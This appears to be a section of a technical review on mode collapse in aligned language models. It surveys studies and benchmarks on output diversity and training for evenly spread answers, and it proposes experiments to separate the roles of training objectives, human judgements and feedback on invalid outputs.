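Crowd workers compared short poems by the 70B base model and two aligned models. On each of four topics, the base model wrote the poem that workers ranked most original, and an aligned model wrote the one they ranked most pleasant. Workers' overall preferences correlated with pleasantness (rank correlation 0.34) but not with originality (−0.08). This fits the view that preference data favour familiar text, although the comparison used only five poems per model on each topic.

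Models with higher scores on standard benchmarks tended to do worse on these tasks, but West and Potts leave open whether the trade-off is inherent. The pattern fits every rival account, since nobody had trained the aligned models to be unpredictable. It does seem general. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that the tuned model chose numbers less uniformly in all 15 usable pairs.

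### Whether evenness carries over to new tasks

A better test of impossibility is to train an assistant to be even and see what else changes. Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, did this with instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B. For each prompt, they minimised

−Σ p*(y) log p(y),

where p*(y) is the desired probability of answer y and p(y) is the model's. The loss is lowest when the two distributions match. They adjusted fewer than 0.1% of the parameters, for at most 50 training steps.

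When the three models chose a number from 1 to 10, training raised their effective number of answers from 3.2, 2.9 and 6.6 to 9.8, 9.9 and 10.0. After training, each model gave exactly ten different answers in 1,000 trials. The original models would have needed a temperature above 10 to spread their choices as widely. So these models can give valid, evenly spread answers on this task, and their earlier collapse on it was not an inherent limit.

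Training on one task would be more useful if it also helped with others. The team trained each model on five groups of simple requests and tested it on a sixth. The table shows the average number of distinct answers per prompt before and after that training.

| Group left out of training | Gemma | Llama 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| First names | 170 to 346 | 129 to 426 | 225 to 493 |
| Countries | 23 to 53 | 18 to 43 | 44 to 72 |
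| Fruits | 21 to 62 | 45 to 61 | 46 to 64 |
| Days and dates | 19 to 23 | 14 to 23 | 23 to 23 |
| Numbers | 16 to 31 | 10 to 32 | 29 to 32 |
| Occupations | 52 to 148 | 193 to 313 | 180 to 305 |

The count rose in 17 of the 18 comparisons, but it includes invalid answers, so an invented fruit would raise it too. The models spread their answers on countries and fruits more widely when training included those groups than when it didn't, so the transfer was incomplete.

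Training on all six groups also affected longer text. In 1,000 invented biographies, the original Llama 2 gave 284 people the first name Evelyn and 764 the birth year 1985. After training, those counts fell to 11 and 211, though none of the training examples were biographies. Scores on MT-Bench, a general test of chat ability, changed little.

Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) repeated the idea on a larger scale in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*. They trained 12 models with up to 27 billion parameters to draw numbers from 24 families of probability distributions, then tested them on 12 other families. The typical error, measured as the distance between the model's sorted samples and ideal ones, fell by a factor of two to four. One of the test families had four separate peaks, although no training family had more than one peak inside its range.

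The gains extended to requests for a random city, animal or food. The number of first tokens needed to cover 90% of the model's probability grew by a factor of ten to a hundred. Most of the models also scored higher on NoveltyBench, but some got worse at arithmetic.

*Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) compares two ways of training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model towards a stated distribution. Supervised training harmed the model's general abilities, while a form of reinforcement learning largely preserved them. The harm therefore depends at least partly on the training method, although this evidence comes from one small model. It gives a reason to doubt that the lost arithmetic is an unavoidable result of greater variety, which a defender of the concentration view could argue.

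Their method samples a group of answers to each prompt and gives each answer the reward

2 × (target probability − its frequency among the other answers).

Suppose the target is a fair coin and eight of nine answers are heads. Each heads answer gets 2 × (0.5 − 7/8) = −0.75 and the single tails answer gets 2 × (0.5 − 0) = 1, so training makes tails more likely. When the prompt described a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, the untrained model gave heads a probability of 67.8%, and the trained model 4.1%. That is still about eight times the target, but the error fell from 67.3 percentage points to 3.6.

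Arabi and colleagues also tried a simpler reward that gave every answer in a group the same score, based on how close the group as a whole was to the target. It did not lower the error because it didn't identify which answers were too common. If this had been the only attempt, the failure might have looked like a limit of reinforcement learning.

Spectrum Tuning provides similar evidence outside mathematics. Sorensen and colleagues tested it on multiple-choice tasks left out of training. Its accuracy matched the base model's in 10 of 15 comparisons, was higher in 3 and lower in 2.

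### From dice to stories

Success with random numbers doesn't show that mode collapse is solvable for stories. The researchers knew every valid number, all of them were equally good, and the model could finish its answer in a token or two. Nobody can list all the good stories about a lighthouse, and some are better than others. The model also has to carry out the plot it chooses, so picking a number doesn't test the argument that a model may lack the capacity to carry out many plans equally well.

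A model that spreads its outputs evenly in one setting may not do so in another. In *Distribution Prompting*, Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025) searched for prompts that would make a model produce a given next-token distribution. They matched targets with very low or very high entropy more closely than targets in between.

Researchers could train a model to choose evenly among numbers and names, then test it on progressively harder tasks. The first could be short programs, where software can recognise valid answers and duplicates, and the last could be stories, with human readers comparing whole sets. If the gain in diversity at equal quality shrank as the answers became harder to produce, this would support the capacity argument. If the gain persisted for programs but not for stories, the difficulty would more likely lie in recognising good and distinct stories.

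### Trends across models

If variety and reliability conflict, the gap in variety between models and a more varied source should persist as models improve. But it should also persist if developers don't train for variety. A narrowing gap is therefore more informative than a persistent one, because it would be evidence against an inherent conflict.

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, a study led from the University of Copenhagen, tracked the variety of factual claims in 27 models released between 2022 and 2025. They covered 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, as follows:

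1. Give the model 200 different prompts on a topic, such as a request for an essay.
2. Have another language model break the answers into single claims, about 70 million in all.
3. Group claims that imply one another.
4. Trim the samples so that they are equally complete, then compute the effective number of different claims from their entropy.

Every model scored below a baseline made from up to 40 Google results per topic. GPT-5 came closest, with 2,621 effective claims, about 16% fewer than the 3,110 for search. The search results were 18.7% more varied than GPT-5's answers, a figure that the University of Copenhagen's press release *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) gives as GPT-5's shortfall.

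Outside the Qwen family, newer models generally produced more varied claims than older ones, so the gap can narrow. The study doesn't show why it narrowed, and most of the improvement disappeared when Wright and colleagues measured embedding similarity instead of counting claims. They trust the claim count more because a statement and its denial can have nearly the same embedding.

Larger models produced less varied output. With other factors held constant, small models had about 219 more effective claims than medium ones, and large models had about 186 fewer. This would follow if competence required concentration, but the study didn't check whether the claims were true, so some of the small models' extra claims may have been mistakes. It also tested no base models, so it can't separate the effect of size from that of post-training.

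Giving the models search results raised their average from about 940 effective claims to about 1,600. The same weights can thus produce much more varied claims, so some of the gap reflects what information the model is given.

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) also found less variety in larger models. The benchmark has 1,100 prompts, including requests for riddles and car recommendations. A classifier counts the distinct answers among ten samples. A second score, utility, rates the quality of each new answer, gives no credit for repeats, and weights each answer 20% less than the one before.

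| Parameters | Model | Utility (maximum 10) | Distinct answers out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Gemma 2 | 4.63 | 5.66 |
| 9B | Gemma 2 | 3.93 | 3.25 |
| 27B | Gemma 2 | 3.77 | 3.03 |
| 1B | Llama 3.2 | 2.81 | 6.74 |
| 3B | Llama 3.2 | 3.24 | 5.10 |
| 8B | Llama 3.1 | 3.76 | 5.24 |
| 70B | Llama 3.3 | 2.87 | 2.49 |
| 405B | Llama 3.1 | 3.39 | 3.20 |

The smallest Llama model gave the most distinct answers but had the lowest utility, so many of its answers were probably poor. The smallest Gemma model scored highest in its family on both measures, so poor answers alone can't explain its variety. The 405B Llama model was more varied than the 70B one, so variety doesn't fall steadily with size, but these two models come from different releases and their post-training may differ.

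Models of similar size can differ greatly in how varied their answers are. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models each survey question 200 times at a temperature of 1. For occupation, the entropy of the answers was 3.82 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.73 for Qwen2.5 7B. If following instructions reduced diversity by a fixed amount, the models would not differ this much, though entropy doesn't measure the quality of the answers.

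All the models in the NoveltyBench table date from 2024, but newer ones have similar problems with randomness. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Baldelli and colleagues cite it as evidence that models stray further from a target distribution when each request is independent, as requests from separate users usually are.

A cleaner test of size would apply one post-training recipe to base models of several sizes and measure validity and variety before and after. The effect of size on a base model seems to depend on the task. West and Potts found that the 70B base model chose numbers less evenly than the 8B one, whereas Springer and colleagues found that the larger base models in their study wrote more varied stories.

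### Varying the objective and the data separately

Commercial recipes change the training objective and the data together. To separate their effects, researchers could train four copies of the same model, one for each combination of two objectives and two sets of judgements. One set would come from ordinary raters, and the other would correct for their preference for familiar text.

Suppose two answers are equally useful, and the reference model prefers the familiar one by 2 to 1. Ordinary judgements give the familiar answer 0.1 more reward, while corrected judgements score the two equally. At β = 0.02, the target distributions have these odds in favour of the familiar answer:

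| Objective | Ordinary judgements | Corrected judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Usual reward with KL penalty | 297 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), with both answers above its threshold | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

If training reaches these targets, either change alone prevents most of the collapse. Other results would point to other causes:

- If the usual objective still produces collapse with corrected judgements, training is missing its target. Gradient ascent, for example, can favour the likelier of two equally rewarded answers.
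- If MARA still produces collapse with ordinary judgements, the bias may have pushed good but unusual answers below the threshold. A new objective would then need better data as well.
- If variety survives only when both change, either fault is enough to cause collapse.
- If all four runs collapse equally, the cause is something they share. It could be a real limit, but it could also be the starting model or too few samples per prompt.

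The most useful combination is corrected data with the usual objective, because it tests whether fair judgements are enough to prevent collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues' 1-or-2 task is a small version of this test, and most of its runs collapsed even though both numbers earned the same reward.

Several studies have run parts of such a design. Springer and colleagues come closest. They tested ordinary and annotation-anchored SFT on both narrower and broader story collections, and found that the effect of the data depended on the method. But anchoring also changes pretraining, so the two methods started from different base models, and the test didn't involve human preferences.

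Dierking and colleagues kept the data one-sided and varied the training method, using SFT, DPO and RLHF. All three reduced steerability, which suggests that none of these objectives prevents the loss when the data always favour the same side. Baldelli and colleagues compared two training methods on the same target distributions. One gave the model the exact probability of each next token, and the other gave it random draws from that distribution. With the same number of updates, the results were statistically indistinguishable. This is unsurprising, because with enough draws both methods have essentially the same optimum.

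Arabi and colleagues varied the reward more but kept the targets fixed. The Olmo 3 comparison varied the data, but the training histories also differed. None of these studies tests each of several objectives with both ordinary and corrected human judgements.

Researchers could start small by simulating judges with a known bias and asking the model for random cities or names. They would then know both the correct distribution and the size of the fault. Arabi and colleagues needed only one to three GPU-hours to train their model on simple distributions. Repeating the experiment with human judgements of stories would cost far more, mainly because good corrected judgements are expensive.

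### Feedback on invalid outputs

The proofs about generation in the limit suggest another test. They show that a learner that sees only valid examples may have to give up breadth to keep its output valid, and that labelled invalid examples can remove this conflict.

Suppose the valid answers are either all whole numbers from 1 to 100, only the even ones, or only the multiples of four, and a learner has to work out which from the examples 4, 8 and 20. To be sure of avoiding errors, it has to keep to the 25 multiples of four. If it then receives many labels that mark odd numbers as invalid, and none that mark an even number as invalid, those labels are good evidence that it can expand to the 50 even numbers.

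An experiment could train two copies of a model on the same valid examples and give one of them labelled invalid examples as well. Training would push both towards an even spread over the answers they classify as valid. If missing information is the obstacle, the copy with invalid examples should cover more valid answers at the same error rate, and its advantage should grow with the number of useful labels. A negative result wouldn't contradict the proofs, because they show that some learner can succeed without showing that gradient descent will find the solution.

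Ordinary reinforcement learning already gives feedback on invalid outputs, but that isn't enough to preserve variety. Rewarding right answers with 1 and wrong ones with 0 produces the same average update as using 0 and −1, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the expected gradient. Neither version rewards a model for spreading probability evenly across the right answers. In the 1-or-2 task, most runs collapsed even though the checker could detect every invalid answer.

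Arabi and colleagues' reward depends on whether an output is valid and how often the model produces it. Invalid outputs have a target probability of zero, so a repeated invalid output gets a negative reward, and valid answers get more reward when they are too rare. The experiments don't measure how much each part contributes. Researchers could test this by removing the penalty for invalid outputs while keeping the reward for rare valid ones.

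### Predictions side by side

The positions make different predictions for most of these tests. Where they agree, as they often do about trends, the result can't separate them.

| Test | If reliability requires concentration | If information about invalid answers is missing | If the objective is at fault | If human judgements are at fault | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train for evenness where the right distribution is known | Other skills decline under every method | Succeeds, because the valid answers are known | Succeeds with a suitable objective | Succeeds, because the target doesn't come from human judges | Succeeds on numbers; effects on other skills vary with model and method |
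| Move from digits to programs and stories | Gains shrink as answers become harder to carry out | Gains shrink where validity is harder to check | Gains last if the objective rewards distinct ideas | Gains last if the judgements are fair | Some transfer to biographies and NoveltyBench; stories unsettled |
| Follow variety as models improve | Gap persists or grows | Gap narrows with better feedback | Gap persists until objectives change | Gap persists until judgements improve | Gap in factual claims narrows in most families; larger models are often less varied |
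| Cross objectives with judgements | Every combination collapses at high reliability | Every combination loses breadth where validity stays uncertain | A new objective restores variety | Corrected judgements restore variety | Partial designs only; equal rewards didn't prevent collapse in the 1-or-2 task |
| Add labelled invalid outputs | No gain in variety at equal reliability | Breadth increases | Little gain unless the objective rewards breadth | Little gain while the bias remains | Proofs show that breadth is possible; a checker alone didn't preserve variety in the 1-or-2 task |
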